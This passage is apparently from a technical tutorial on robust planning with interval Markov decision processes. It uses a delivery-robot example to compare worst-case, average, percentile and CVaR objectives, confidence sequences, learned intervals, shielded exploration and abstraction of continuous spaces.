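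In late 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues found that neither PRISM nor IntervalMDP.jl had a sound stopping rule for undiscounted objectives on interval models. Rerunning the model with a tighter tolerance is a useful check, but it can miss the error when convergence is slow. With a tolerance of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the computed value for the state with a true value of 0.5 would still be only about 0.4. A planner who needs a certified error should use a program that computes both lower and upper bounds, such as Meggendorfer and colleagues' prototype.

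## Choosing between worst-case, average and percentile objectives

A robust value describes only the worst model in the set. That model may be very unlikely, but an interval model does not include how likely each possibility is. The guarantee of 0.640 for "short" assumes that the corridor traps the robot on 35 percent of trips, although it did so on only 1 of the 20 logged trips. If all distributions over G, X and D were equally likely before the first trip, then by Bayes' rule the probability, given the log, that the corridor traps the robot at least 35 percent of the time is only about 0.1 percent.

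### Is the worst case too cautious?

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. Rectangular sets add to this conservatism because they allow the worst values in every state at once. If a route has ten corridors, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of being near the bad end of its interval, the chance that all ten are bad is one in ten billion, but the robust value is calculated for that case.

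The robust guarantee holds even when the wind is not at its worst. The objection to worst-case planning is that it may choose a policy that performs much worse in likely models to gain a little in a very unlikely one.

The main reply is that a planner often has no likelihoods to use, as Badings and colleagues argued for the car of unknown mass. The figure of 0.1 percent depends on assuming that all distributions were equally likely at first, and someone who knew that such corridors are often blocked would get a higher figure. The robust policy can also still be reasonable when the worst case is implausible. The same calculation gives a probability of about 24 percent that the corridor traps the robot more than 12 percent of the time, which is roughly where "long" becomes the better choice.

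### Scoring a policy across many models

Sometimes a planner has evidence for a distribution over the models. Suppose a company has installed the robot in many buildings, and its records show that each building matches the worst, the nominal or the best model in the set. A building's model never changes.

| Model | Share of buildings | "Short" | "Long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 10% | 0.640 | 0.844 |
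| Nominal | 70% | 0.944 | 0.875 |
| Best | 20% | 0.977 | 0.904 |

Let V be a policy's value in a randomly chosen building. The simplest score is the average, E[V]. Another is a percentile of V, also called the value at risk:

VaR_α(V) = inf { x : P(V ≤ x) > 1 − α }.

With α = 0.80, for example, at least 80 percent of buildings have a value of VaR_α or higher. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction 1 − α of buildings, and one can compute it as

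CVaR_α(V) = max over ξ of [ ξ − E[max(ξ − V, 0)] / (1 − α) ].

CVaR approaches the average as α falls to 0 and the worst case as α rises to 1. The entropic risk measure gives bad models extra weight through an exponential:

ERM_β(V) = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βV)].

Negative values of β express caution. As β approaches zero the measure approaches the average, and as β goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst case. These criteria rank the robot's two policies differently:

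| Criterion | "Short" | "Long" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.640 | 0.844 | Long |
| Percentile, α = 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.844 | Long |
| CVaR, α = 0.80 | 0.792 | 0.860 | Long |
| Entropic, β = −10 | 0.836 | 0.876 | Long |
| Average | 0.920 | 0.878 | Short |
| Percentile, α = 0.80 | 0.944 | 0.875 | Short |
| Best case | 0.977 | 0.904 | Short |

The percentile at α = 0.80 does not depend on the worst model, which covers only 10 percent of buildings, so "Short" would still score 0.944 if it always failed under that model. CVaR at the same α does depend on it, because half of the worst 20 percent of buildings have that model. "Short" has the higher CVaR only if the tail covers more than about 40 percent of buildings. The best-case row is the optimistic value, which does not account for any risk.

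Computing these scores for two given policies and three models is easy, but finding the best policy is much harder when the model is fixed but unknown, because a good policy may need to remember what has happened. According to Benyamine and colleagues, Le Tallec proved in 2007 that maximizing the average is NP-hard even for two equally likely models, and Delage and Mannor showed in 2010 that percentile optimization is NP-hard for general distributions. Benyamine and colleagues list the difficulty of the CVaR and entropic versions as unknown.

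An interval model can still account for likelihood in a percentile objective if the modeller chooses how much probability the uncertainty set should cover. If the set contains the true model with probability at least α, a policy's worst-case value over that set is a lower bound on its percentile VaR_α. The company could leave out the worst model and use the intervals spanned by the other two, which cover 90 percent of buildings. The robust policy is then "short", with a guarantee of 0.944. The bound may be loose, since a rectangular set also includes combinations that no building has.

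### Guarantees from sampled models

Scenario methods require only that a planner can draw models at random. They are useful for parametric MDPs, where transition probabilities depend on shared unknowns such as wind speed or floor wetness. The planner draws N sets of parameter values, computes a policy's value in each resulting MDP and takes the lowest.

Suppose the planner chooses a policy before sampling N models, then records the policy's lowest value among them. The policy can fall below this value in more than a share ε of possible models only if all N samples miss the worst ε of the distribution, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.01, 299 samples bring this probability below 5 percent. So, with 95 percent confidence, the policy achieves at least the lowest sampled value in at least 99 percent of models, however many parameters there are.

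The lowest of many sampled values can be very low, so a planner can decide in advance to draw more samples and discard the few lowest. The fifth-lowest of 1,000 samples gives the same guarantee as the lowest of 299.

Sampling also preserves dependencies between transition probabilities. On the route through the tiled hall and up the dusty ramp, each sampled wetness determines both crossing probabilities, so every sample gives a value of at least 0.76, whereas the lowest value under the interval model is 0.64.

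The guarantee covers a policy chosen in advance. A planner who uses the samples to pick the best of several policies needs fresh samples to test the winner, or more samples to begin with. For two candidate policies, the union bound raises the required number of samples from 299 to 368. Finding a good policy for each sampled model separately is also not enough, because the robot has to choose one policy without knowing which model it is in.

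Badings and colleagues note that robustness against, say, 99 percent of a distribution is usually less conservative than full robustness, but that it can be extremely difficult to determine which 1 percent to disregard. Sampling doesn't solve this problem because it can miss rare cases. If one building in 1,000 has a staircase at the end of the corridor, there is a 74 percent chance that a sample of 299 buildings includes no such building. The guarantee is still correct, since it allows 1 percent of exceptions, but someone responsible for a building with the staircase would want to know about it.

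### Risk over models and risk over outcomes

CVaR and similar measures also appear in work on "risk-averse" MDPs, where they have a different purpose. There the transition probabilities are known, and the risk measure applies to the total reward of a single run. The criteria above first average over runs within each model, then apply the risk measure across models. With ρ for the risk measure and P for the transition probabilities, the two objectives are

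risk over outcomes: ρ( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ), with P known,

risk over models: ρ( E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | P ] ), with P random.

A fair coin toss that pays 0 or 100 is risky in the first sense but not in the second, because the only possible model has an expected payment of 50.

For the robot, a run either succeeds or fails, so in a known model the probability of success determines the whole distribution of outcomes. "Short" succeeds more often in the nominal model, so even the most cautious planner has no reason to prefer "long" unless the model is uncertain.

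Papers don't always make clear which kind of risk they mean, and their notation varies. Badings and colleagues describe CVaR as a compromise between the average and the worst case, but they apply it to random outcomes and reverse the scale of α, so that α = 1 gives the average.

### Which criteria allow planning state by state

It is natural to try to adapt the robust Bellman equation to other criteria by replacing nature's minimum with, for example, a CVaR. For a fixed policy the update would be

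(TV)(s) = ρ( Σₛ′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] ),

where a is the policy's action in s and p is now a random distribution over next states. For any monotone ρ that rises by c whenever its argument rises by c, Benyamine and colleagues show that this update is a contraction, so it converges to a unique answer. The question is whether the answer equals ρ applied to the policy's value.

Their main theorem settles this for discounted rewards. It concerns criteria ρ that depend only on the distribution of the value and are monotone, which means that a value at least as high in every model never gets a lower score. Constant criteria are excluded. The Bellman equation has to hold in every finite MDP whose random transition probabilities are independent between states and have a convex set of possible values. Models can be fixed at the start or redrawn independently at every step, as under static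 and dynamic uncertainty. The only criteria that pass are:

| Requirement on ρ | Model fixed at the start | Model redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Worst case, best case | Worst case, best case, average |
| Continuous instead of monotone | None | Average |

The result is the same whether the equation must evaluate every stationary policy or only find the optimal value. The second row comes from a separate theorem about continuous criteria, meaning those that change only slightly when the quantiles of the value change slightly. The worst case isn't continuous in this sense, because adding a very bad model with a tiny probability can change it greatly.

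Critics who find the worst case too conservative want a criterion that accounts for how likely each model is. The worst case depends only on which models are possible, so any distribution that covers the whole uncertainty set gives the same robust value. But when the true model is fixed, the theorem leaves only the worst and best cases, neither of which depends on how likely each model is.

A two-state example shows how the average fails. A process earns 1 at every step that begins in the state Start. It then stays there with probability X and otherwise moves to End, where it earns nothing more. X is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and γ = ½. If X is fixed, the value of Start is 1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + …, or 1/(1 − X/2), and its average over X is 2 ln 2, about 1.386. Putting this average into the Bellman update gives

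1 + ½ · ½ · 1.386 = 1.347,

so the true average isn't a solution of the equation. Repeating the update leads to 4/3, which is the correct average only if X is redrawn at every step.

The update is wrong because it ignores the evidence about X from past transitions. A process that is still in Start after one step probably has a high X, so its average future value is about 1.545. Using this number gives 1 + ½ · ½ · 1.545, which is 1.386 again. If X is redrawn at every step, past transitions give no information about its next value, so the planner can replace every unknown probability with its average and solve an ordinary MDP.

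### Why so few criteria survive

The proof uses a small model with no choices. From the start, the process goes left with a random probability Z and right otherwise. The expected return is X on the left and Y on the right, and X, Y and Z are independent. If the Bellman equation holds, one can replace X and Y by their scores without changing the result:

ρ( γ(ZX + (1 − Z)Y) ) = ρ( γ(Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)) ).

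Benyamine and colleagues derive three properties from this equation. The score of a constant is the constant itself, multiplying a value by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number, and the score of a sum of independent values is the sum of their scores.

These properties already exclude most popular criteria. Take two independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1. The average of the worst half is 0.25 for each value, which adds up to 0.5, but the average of the worst half of their sum is 0.667, because both values are rarely low together. CVaR therefore fails the sum rule. So does the percentile with α = 0.80, which is 0.2 for each value but 0.63 for the sum, rather than 0.4. The entropic measure satisfies the sum rule in this example but fails the scaling rule, because doubling all values also doubles the effect of β.

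For monotone criteria, the next step uses a theorem that Mu, Pomatto and colleagues proved in 2024. It shows that a monotone criterion that leaves constants unchanged and obeys the sum rule must be a weighted mixture of entropic measures with different values of β. The theorem covers all bounded random variables, but the Bellman conditions cover only those whose possible values form an interval. To cover the rest, Benyamine and colleagues add independent uniform noise, which fills the gaps between possible values, and then subtract the noise's score.

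Scaling a value by c has the same effect on an entropic measure as replacing β by cβ and multiplying the result by c. The mixture can obey the scaling rule only if all its weight is on values of β that scaling doesn't move, which are minus infinity, zero and plus infinity. The criterion is then

ρ(X) = w₁ · min X + w₂ · E[X] + w₃ · max X,

with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

Setting Y to zero in the first equation shows that ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X) for independent non-negative values. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, each has the score w₂/2 + w₃. Their product has minimum 0, mean ¼ and maximum 1, so its score is w₂/4 + w₃. Therefore

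w₂/4 + w₃ = (w₂/2 + w₃)²,

which rearranges to w₂(1 − w₂)/4 + w₁w₃ = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero, and one of the three weights must be 1. This leaves the worst case, the average and the best case. The two-state example then rules out the average for fixed models, while earlier work had already shown that the remaining criteria satisfy the Bellman equation.

The proof is shorter if ρ is continuous. The average of many independent copies of X has the same score as X, by the sum and scaling rules. That average approaches the constant E[X] by the law of large numbers, so ρ(X) = E[X] by continuity.

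### Planning without the simple Bellman equation

The theorem excludes only equations with one value per state of the original model, so one alternative is to enlarge the states. For risk over outcomes, a planner can optimize CVaR by adding the reward collected so far to each state. It can optimize a percentile by adding the current risk level, but this doesn't work for CVaR, so each criterion needs its own construction. For risk over models, Benyamine and colleagues suggest that enlarging the states might work but give no general method.

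Another option is to apply the risk measure again at every step. These nested criteria have a Bellman equation by construction, but they measure a different quantity. In the two-state example with a fixed X, the average over the worst half of models is 1.151, while taking the worst half at every step gives 1.143. The difference is small here, but the nested value has no simple meaning, and in general it can depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

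A planner can also adjust a policy directly by gradient ascent on the chosen criterion, which requires only estimates of how the criterion changes with the policy. However, the best stationary policy may be worse than one with memory, so the search may have to include policies with memory, which are harder to represent.

### Choosing among equally robust policies

Abate and colleagues keep the worst-case objective but add a criterion for choosing among policies that share the best worst-case value. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for a policy that is both robust and best-effort, and prove that one always exists for discounted rewards and s-rectangular sets.

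In their example, the planner wants to move from a state with no reward to one with a reward of 1 per step. The first action succeeds with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and the second succeeds with probability 2ξ. If ξ = 0, neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero and counts as robust. Yet the second action is better for every other ξ, and always choosing it is the only best-effort policy.

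Their algorithm narrows down the candidates in up to four steps:

1. Find all policies with the best worst-case value. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest best-case value, and stop if only one remains.
3. Compute the worst and best models for one remaining policy. In each state, keep the actions whose value rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst model towards the best.
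4. If there is still a tie, keep the actions whose value rises most slowly on reaching the best model, since they were higher just before it.

The slopes are informative because a policy's value at a state is a ratio of two linear functions of that state's probabilities when the probabilities at all other states are fixed. Along a line between two models, the values and slopes at both ends determine this ratio, so two policies that match on all four have the same value at every model in between. The theorem for the last two steps also requires the line to pass through the interior of the uncertainty set, and the other cases need separate treatment.

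Abate and colleagues tested ways to choose between actions with the same worst case on grids where a robot tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays in place. For each direction, the robot has one action with a fixed slipping probability p and another whose slipping probability lies in an interval with p as its upper end. Both have the same worst case, but the second is never worse. On a grid with 10,000 states, PRISM chose the second action in 85 percent of states when the model listed it first and in 21 percent when the model listed it last. A second run of value iteration, which optimized the best case over only the actions that were optimal in the worst case, chose it in every state and increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds. On a 900-state s-rectangular model, using the researchers' own unoptimized code, the second run increased the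 time from 163 to 274 seconds, while comparing slopes instead increased it to only 172.

The experiments were designed to include ties. Exact ties are probably rarer in a model learned from data, and the method has no effect without one. In the robot's model, "long" is the only robust policy, so it is already best-effort. As a next step, Abate and colleagues propose considering policies whose worst-case value is close to the best. For the robot, "short" would be considered only if the planner accepted a loss of 0.204 in worst-case value.

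### Which criterion suits the robot

The choice depends on what the company has promised and what it knows. If a contract requires a success rate of at least 80 percent in every building, only "long" meets it, with a worst-case value of 0.844. If the contract requires 90 percent success in four out of five buildings, only "short" meets it.

The average is the right criterion if the company cares about the total number of successful deliveries. With one delivery in each of 1,000 buildings, "short" would succeed about 920 times and "long" about 878 times. As in the earlier comparison of two models, "short" has the better average as long as the worst model applies to fewer than about a quarter of buildings. CVaR suits a company that can accept some bad buildings but wants to limit how bad their results are on average.

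A first installation in an unfamiliar building may have no comparable records, only the log of 20 corridor trips. The worst-case objective has an advantage here because it needs no distribution over the transition probabilities. Choosing "long" despite its lower nominal success rate may be justified if a stranded robot would block a hospital corridor, but perhaps not if it would only delay the post.

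## Gathering more data while acting

If the robot's guarantee is too weak, the company can let it make more trips. Planning then becomes a loop of solving the interval MDP, acting, counting where each action led, and recomputing the intervals from the larger counts. The loop can end when the lower and upper bounds on the achievable value are close enough. However, ordinary confidence intervals assume that the length of the log was fixed in advance, and here it depends on the data collected. The robot's policy also now determines which transitions it learns about.

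### Why repeated checks weaken a confidence interval

Checking a 95 percent confidence interval at many sample sizes makes it more likely that the interval will miss the true probability at least once. For an average with normally distributed errors, checking at ten equally spaced sample sizes raises the chance of at least one miss from 5 to about 19 percent.

These misses can become more common when the data determine when sampling stops. Suppose the corridor leads to G with probability 0.795, and the robot keeps entering it until the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower than 0.20. These intervals are narrowest when nearly every trip succeeds, so a lucky run ends the experiment early. If the first 17 trips all succeed, the robot stops with the interval [0.805, 1]. It can also stop after 25 successes in 26 trips, with [0.804, 0.999], or after 31 in 33, with [0.798, 0.993]. All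 three intervals lie above the true value. The robot stops in one of these three ways in 4.1 percent of experiments, whereas with a fixed sample size the lower end would be too high in at most 2.5 percent.

The width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of trips, so waiting until a single interval is narrow does no harm. But planners usually wait until the bounds on the whole model's value are close, and the gap between those bounds also depends on the estimates.

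Kueffner and colleagues prove that an interval checked endlessly can be certain to miss the true probability at some point. This happens for some true probability and any small enough δ when the interval contains the point estimate and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as all the standard ones do. The result follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the error of an average keeps returning to a size of about √(ln ln n / n). That size eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

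The two curves can cross very late. For a fair coin and Hoeffding's interval with δ = 0.05, they cross only at about 2 × 10¹⁷ tosses. Kueffner and colleagues indeed found no case in which existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably. But most of the earlier methods they reviewed allow the full error probability again in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

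### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … with

P( p is in Cₙ for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval is correct with probability at least 1 − δ only for each sample size n separately. The intervals in a confidence sequence are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the planner may stop collecting data at any time and for any reason.

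The simplest construction divides δ among the checks. The i-th check can have an error probability of 6δ/(π²i²), since these shares add up to δ. If the robot checks after every trip and uses Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, the half-width after 2,000 trips is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single planned check. If it checks only when the number of trips has doubled, the half-width after 2,048 trips is 0.047, but the interval stays the same between checks.

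Halving the share at each check can prevent the interval from shrinking toward zero width. With a check every 100 trips, the half-width never falls below 0.059, however long the robot continues. This is because the logarithm of 2ⁱ grows in proportion to the number of checks, i, and so does the number of trips.

A better construction treats every candidate value q of the unknown probability as a bet. A gambler who doubts q starts with a capital of 1. Before each trip, the gambler predicts success with probability u, for instance (successes so far + 1) / (trips so far + 2). Afterwards the capital is multiplied by u/q if the trip succeeds and by (1 − u)/(1 − q) if it fails. If q is the true probability, the expected multiplier is

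q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the capital in a fair game that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The planner can therefore discard every q against which the gambler's capital has passed 1/δ.

After 18 successes in 20 corridor trips, the capital is 263 against q = 0.5 and 0.17 against q = 0.9. With δ = 0.05 the limit is 20, which rules out q = 0.5 but not q = 0.9. The remaining values form the interval [0.590, 0.996]. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data is [0.683, 0.988], but it is valid only if the number of trips was fixed at 20 in advance.

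Kueffner and colleagues extend the bet to the whole distribution over next states, which avoids dividing δ among them. The remaining distributions form a curved set, so the greedy procedure for intervals doesn't apply. When the log contains every next state at least once, the worst distribution gives next state s′ a probability proportional to

count(s′) / (η + V(s′)),

and a one-dimensional search finds the right η. Next states with low values get more than their observed share. In tests on single distributions, this "value test" was sometimes more precise than Clopper-Pearson intervals that used the whole error budget at one sample size, because it bounds the average value directly.

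They also change the loop. The usual method divides the error budget first among rounds and then among states and actions. Theirs divides it once, among state-action pairs, and runs a confidence sequence for each pair. The bounds then hold after every move, so the program can update values locally during sampling and steer towards the actions that currently look best.

They compared 20 versions on standard models, repeating each run ten times. A score of 4 means that a method needed on average four times as many samples as the best method on each model:

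| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequences, value test | 1.3 |
| Confidence sequences, betting on single transitions | 1.5 |
| Separate rounds, Clopper-Pearson, slowly falling budget shares | 5.9 |
| Separate rounds, Clopper-Pearson, halved budget shares | 19 |
| Corrected version of a 2019 algorithm | 50 |

The headline 50-fold reduction in samples comes from comparing the 2019 algorithm with the best method on each model. Compared with the value test alone, the reduction is closer to 40-fold. A well-tuned method with separate rounds needs only about 4.5 times as many samples as the value test. All of these methods assume that the modeller knows which transitions are possible and that the probabilities don't change.

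Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, drop the first assumption and give a guarantee only in the limit. Their algorithm works in stages. At stage k it guesses that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and collects enough data to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum, with an error probability of 1/2ᵏ if the guess is right. In the robot's nominal model the smallest probability is 0.05 and the two policies differ by 0.069, so from stage 5 on, every successful stage returns "short". The error probabilities of those stages add up to 1/16. Because the sum over all stages is finite, only finitely many stages fail, and after some point the algorithm returns only optimal policies. The robot can't tell when it has reached that point, because that depends on the unknown probabilities.

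### Intervals that adapt to surprises

Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier built the loop around a different kind of interval. It starts from a guess and moves with the data. Each bound has a weight n, as if it summarized n earlier trips. When k of N new trips end in a given next state, the rule for both of its bounds is

new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N).

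The method has two weights, initially 5 and 10 in the experiments, and normally uses the larger one. If the observed share of any next state is below its lower bound, the data contradict the model, so the method uses the smaller weight for all of that action's lower bounds to make the new data count for more. It does the same for the upper bounds if any share is above its upper bound. Both weights then increase by N.

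Suppose the robot starts out knowing nothing about the corridor, makes the 20 trips in its log and then makes 20 more, of which 10 end in G, 9 in X and 1 in D:

| Next state | Start | After 20 trips | After 40 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | [0.0001, 0.9999] | [0.600, 0.933] | [0.556, 0.741] |
| X | [0.0001, 0.9999] | [0.033, 0.367] | [0.219, 0.404] |
| D | [0.0001, 0.9999] | [0.033, 0.367] | [0.041, 0.226] |

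The first batch agrees with the starting intervals, so the lower bound for G becomes (10 × 0.0001 + 18)/30, or 0.600. The weights are then 25 and 30. In the second batch, G's share is 0.50, below its lower bound, and X's share is 0.45, above its upper bound, so both bounds use the weight 25. The new lower bound for G is (25 × 0.600 + 10)/45, or 0.556.

A contradiction can widen an interval if it affects only the lower or only the upper bounds, because the two then have different weights. Here it affects both, and the interval for G still narrows, from a width of 0.333 to 0.185. If the corridor has changed and the true probability of G is now 0.50, the new interval does not contain it. Later batches would lower the interval.

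If the true probabilities stay fixed, the intervals converge to them, but no finite amount of data guarantees that the intervals contain them. The intervals narrow in proportion to 1/N, while the sampling error falls only as 1/√N. After 2,000 detour trips in one batch, the interval for G would be 0.005 wide, about half the standard error of the estimate. If the true probability were 0.70, only about 17 percent of logs would give an interval that contains it.

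Suilen and colleagues nevertheless found the method useful on six test problems: a chain of 30 states, aircraft avoidance, a slippery grid, a choice among 99 gambles, and two versions of a betting game. They ran every experiment 100 times and compared four ways of learning the model. Linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy first in every problem, though Hoeffding intervals did about equally well on the chain and the grid. Policies based on point estimates often performed worse than predicted. The robust values from all three interval methods were generally valid lower bounds, with some exceptions. An interval can miss the true probability without invalidating the robust value, probably because errors in different transitions partly cancel out and the robust value assumes the worst case in every interval.

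The fourth method, an adaptation of the reinforcement-learning algorithm UCRL2, was the slowest. On the chain it needed about 100,000 trajectories to recover from a bad early estimate, compared with about 100 for the other two interval methods. The comparison put this method at a disadvantage, because the adaptation took UCRL2's formula for the radius of an L1 ball and used that radius as the half-width of every interval. On the 30-state chain, this half-width stays above 1, and so excludes nothing, until the log has more than 6,000 records of an action.

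Linearly updating intervals had the clearest advantage when the environment changed. In one test, the chain's transition probabilities were swapped after 100 to 100,000 trajectories. With its weights capped so that old data could never dominate, this was the only method to reach optimal policies both before and after the change. A lower cap made it adapt faster but converge more slowly.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses a simplified version of the rule with one weight. It notes that the learned model is not guaranteed to contain the true MDP, but reports that the intervals are tighter and were reliable in experiments. Its appendix gives the starting weight as zero, which would make both bounds equal to k/N, so the experiments presumably used a positive weight. Kueffner and colleagues list the 2022 paper among those that reuse the error budget,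 which affects the paper's Hoeffding version.

### Optimistic exploration and pessimistic protection

Whether the robot enters the corridor depends on how it uses the intervals. A robot that acts on optimistic values chooses "short", worth up to 0.977, over "long", worth up to 0.904. If the corridor is worse than hoped, data from the trips lower the upper bound for "short" until "long" looks better. Suilen and colleagues explore in this way but return a robust policy, so the optimism affects only which data they collect.

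This works well in a simulator, where a stuck robot does no harm. Suppose a real robot starts with no corridor records, and the corridor actually traps it 35 percent of the time. With Hoeffding intervals and the table's limit of 0.10 on D, an optimistic robot would enter the corridor about 60 times before giving up, and get stuck about 21 times.

A robot that acts on robust values has the opposite problem. It keeps choosing "long", so it collects no new corridor data and its corridor intervals never narrow. If the nominal model is correct, this permanently lowers its probability of success by seven percentage points. "Short" would have a better worst-case value than "long" after about 285 corridor trips with the same proportions of outcomes as the log, but the robot has made only 20 and will make no more under this policy.

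Pessimism makes more sense when nobody can collect more data. In safe policy improvement, the planner has only a fixed log, usually produced by the policy now in use, and wants a new policy that is not worse. With an interval model, a sufficient condition is

min over P in U of [ V(new; P) − V(old; P) ] ≥ −ζ,

where ζ is the largest acceptable loss. If U contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds with the same probability.

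This criterion differs from maximizing the robust value, because it compares both policies in the same model. With the robot's intervals, "short" can be up to 0.26 worse than "long", and "long" can be up to 0.13 worse than "short". If the company tolerates only a small loss, neither switch is safe, and it should keep its current policy. Maximizing the robust value would select "long" regardless of the current policy. A common method therefore keeps the old policy's choices wherever the log has too few records and optimizes only the rest. Wienhöft, Suilen and others gave guarantees of this kind in *More for Less* (2023).

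### Shielding an agent while it learns

A compromise is to let an agent explore but use a shield to block actions that look too dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues studied this in August 2026 with agents using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action directly. In their default setting, the shield permits an action only if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest.

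An interval model gives this safety probability a lower and an upper bound. Suppose an action leads to an accident with a probability between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A robust shield blocks the action, and an optimistic shield permits it. As the agent acts, it adds to the transition counts, and the program uses them to recompute the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

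They compared three estimators: smoothed point estimates, Hoeffding intervals and linearly updating intervals. The default combines the last of these with a robust shield. The table shows the average reward of its final policies and the probability of an unsafe episode:

| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Avoid another aircraft | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Get past a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
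| Sinkholes | Reach goals among holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Choose a safe or a lucrative road | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the crossroads agent earned a reward of 9.57 and was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes, while the gravity agent earned 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2 percent, even though its training included penalties for accidents. With a shield computed from gravity's true probabilities, the gravity agent earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5 percent of episodes. When the probabilities had to be learned, it earned less than half that reward at a similar level of safety.

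Results also depended on the lookahead, the number of steps ahead that the shield considered. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer at the crossroads, the agent took the lucrative road and was again unsafe 40.1 percent of the time. In the gravity environment, a lookahead of 6 steps gave a reward of 24.61 with 47.1 percent unsafe episodes, while 200 steps gave 1.24 with 1.5 percent. More frequent updates did not reliably help. In the antlion environment, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward to −10.74 and raised the unsafe share to 9.7 percent.

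The aircraft result, 8.3 percent unsafe, shows that caution can make an agent less safe. The agent first finds a mediocre route, and visiting it often narrows the intervals there. Other routes keep wide intervals and so look worse. Because the robust shield treats untried actions like those known to be risky, it keeps the agent on the familiar route even if an untried one is safer.

To counter this, Brorholt and colleagues have the agent take a random action 5 percent of the time, chosen from all actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new ones once it had an acceptable route, and it missed routes with higher rewards in the antlion and gravity environments. But the unrestricted random steps are unprotected. As an alternative, they suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, which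 puts most of the risk at the beginning.

The delivery robot could use the same 5 percent rule. Half of its random choices at J would be "short", so it would need about 10,600 visits to J to make the missing 265 corridor trips, and even in the nominal model it would get stuck on about 13 of those trips. If the company knows how failures in the corridor and on the detour are linked, it can avoid these extra corridor trips, because the detour trips the cautious robot already makes also narrow the corridor's intervals.

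## Intervals from simplified models and from unobserved causes

The robot's corridor intervals are wide only because it has made few trips, so more trips narrow them. Intervals can also be wide because a model treats many positions as one state, or because they describe what would have happened on a past trip if the robot had acted differently. Robust value iteration works the same way for all of these intervals, but more data of the same kind may not narrow these other intervals.

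### Dividing a continuous space into regions

A robot's position is continuous, but an interval MDP has finitely many states. A modeller can therefore divide the space into regions and make each region a state. The resulting finite model is an abstraction of the real system.

Suppose the delivery robot has to stop in a loading bay at the end of a straight passage. The approach covers positions from 0 to 1 metre and the bay covers positions from 1 to 2 metres. Leaving this stretch at either end counts as failure. The only action is to drive 0.8 metres forward, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.2 metres. From position x, the robot stops in the bay with probability

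P(bay | x) = Φ(6 − 5x) − Φ(1 − 5x),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This depends on x, but the finite model records only that the robot is somewhere on the approach. The interval for a transition from region s to region s′ therefore has to cover every starting position in s:

l(s, a, s′) = min over x in s of P(next position in s′ | x, a),

u(s, a, s′) = max over x in s of P(next position in s′ | x, a).

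For a robot on the approach, this gives:

| Next region | Lower bound | Attained at | Upper bound | Attained at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.00003 | x near 1 | 0.841 | x = 0 |
| Bay | 0.159 | x = 0 | 0.988 | x = 0.7 |
| Outside | almost 0 | x = 0.2 | 0.159 | x near 1 |

In the worst case, the greedy procedure assigns probability 0.159 to the outside, 0.159 to the bay and the remaining 0.683 to the approach, where the robot tries again. The guaranteed probability of eventually reaching the bay is 0.159/0.317, or 0.50.

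The real robot does much better, with a chance of success of at least 0.84. The chance is lowest just before the bay, where the robot may overshoot. The finite model gives a much lower guarantee because it combines the low chance of reaching the bay from x = 0 with the high chance of overshooting from x near 1, and no single position has both. Splitting the approach in half raises the guarantee to 0.87 for starts in the first half and 0.84 for starts in the second.

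### What carries over to the real system

A policy for the finite model becomes a controller for the real robot, which looks up the region it is in and takes the action the policy assigns there. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that the controller's true probability of success lies between the policy's worst-case and best-case values in the interval MDP. This holds because, wherever the robot is within a region, its true distribution over next regions satisfies the interval bounds. The robot's exact position within a region differs from visit to visit, so the transition probabilities vary too. The robust value covers this dynamic uncertainty.

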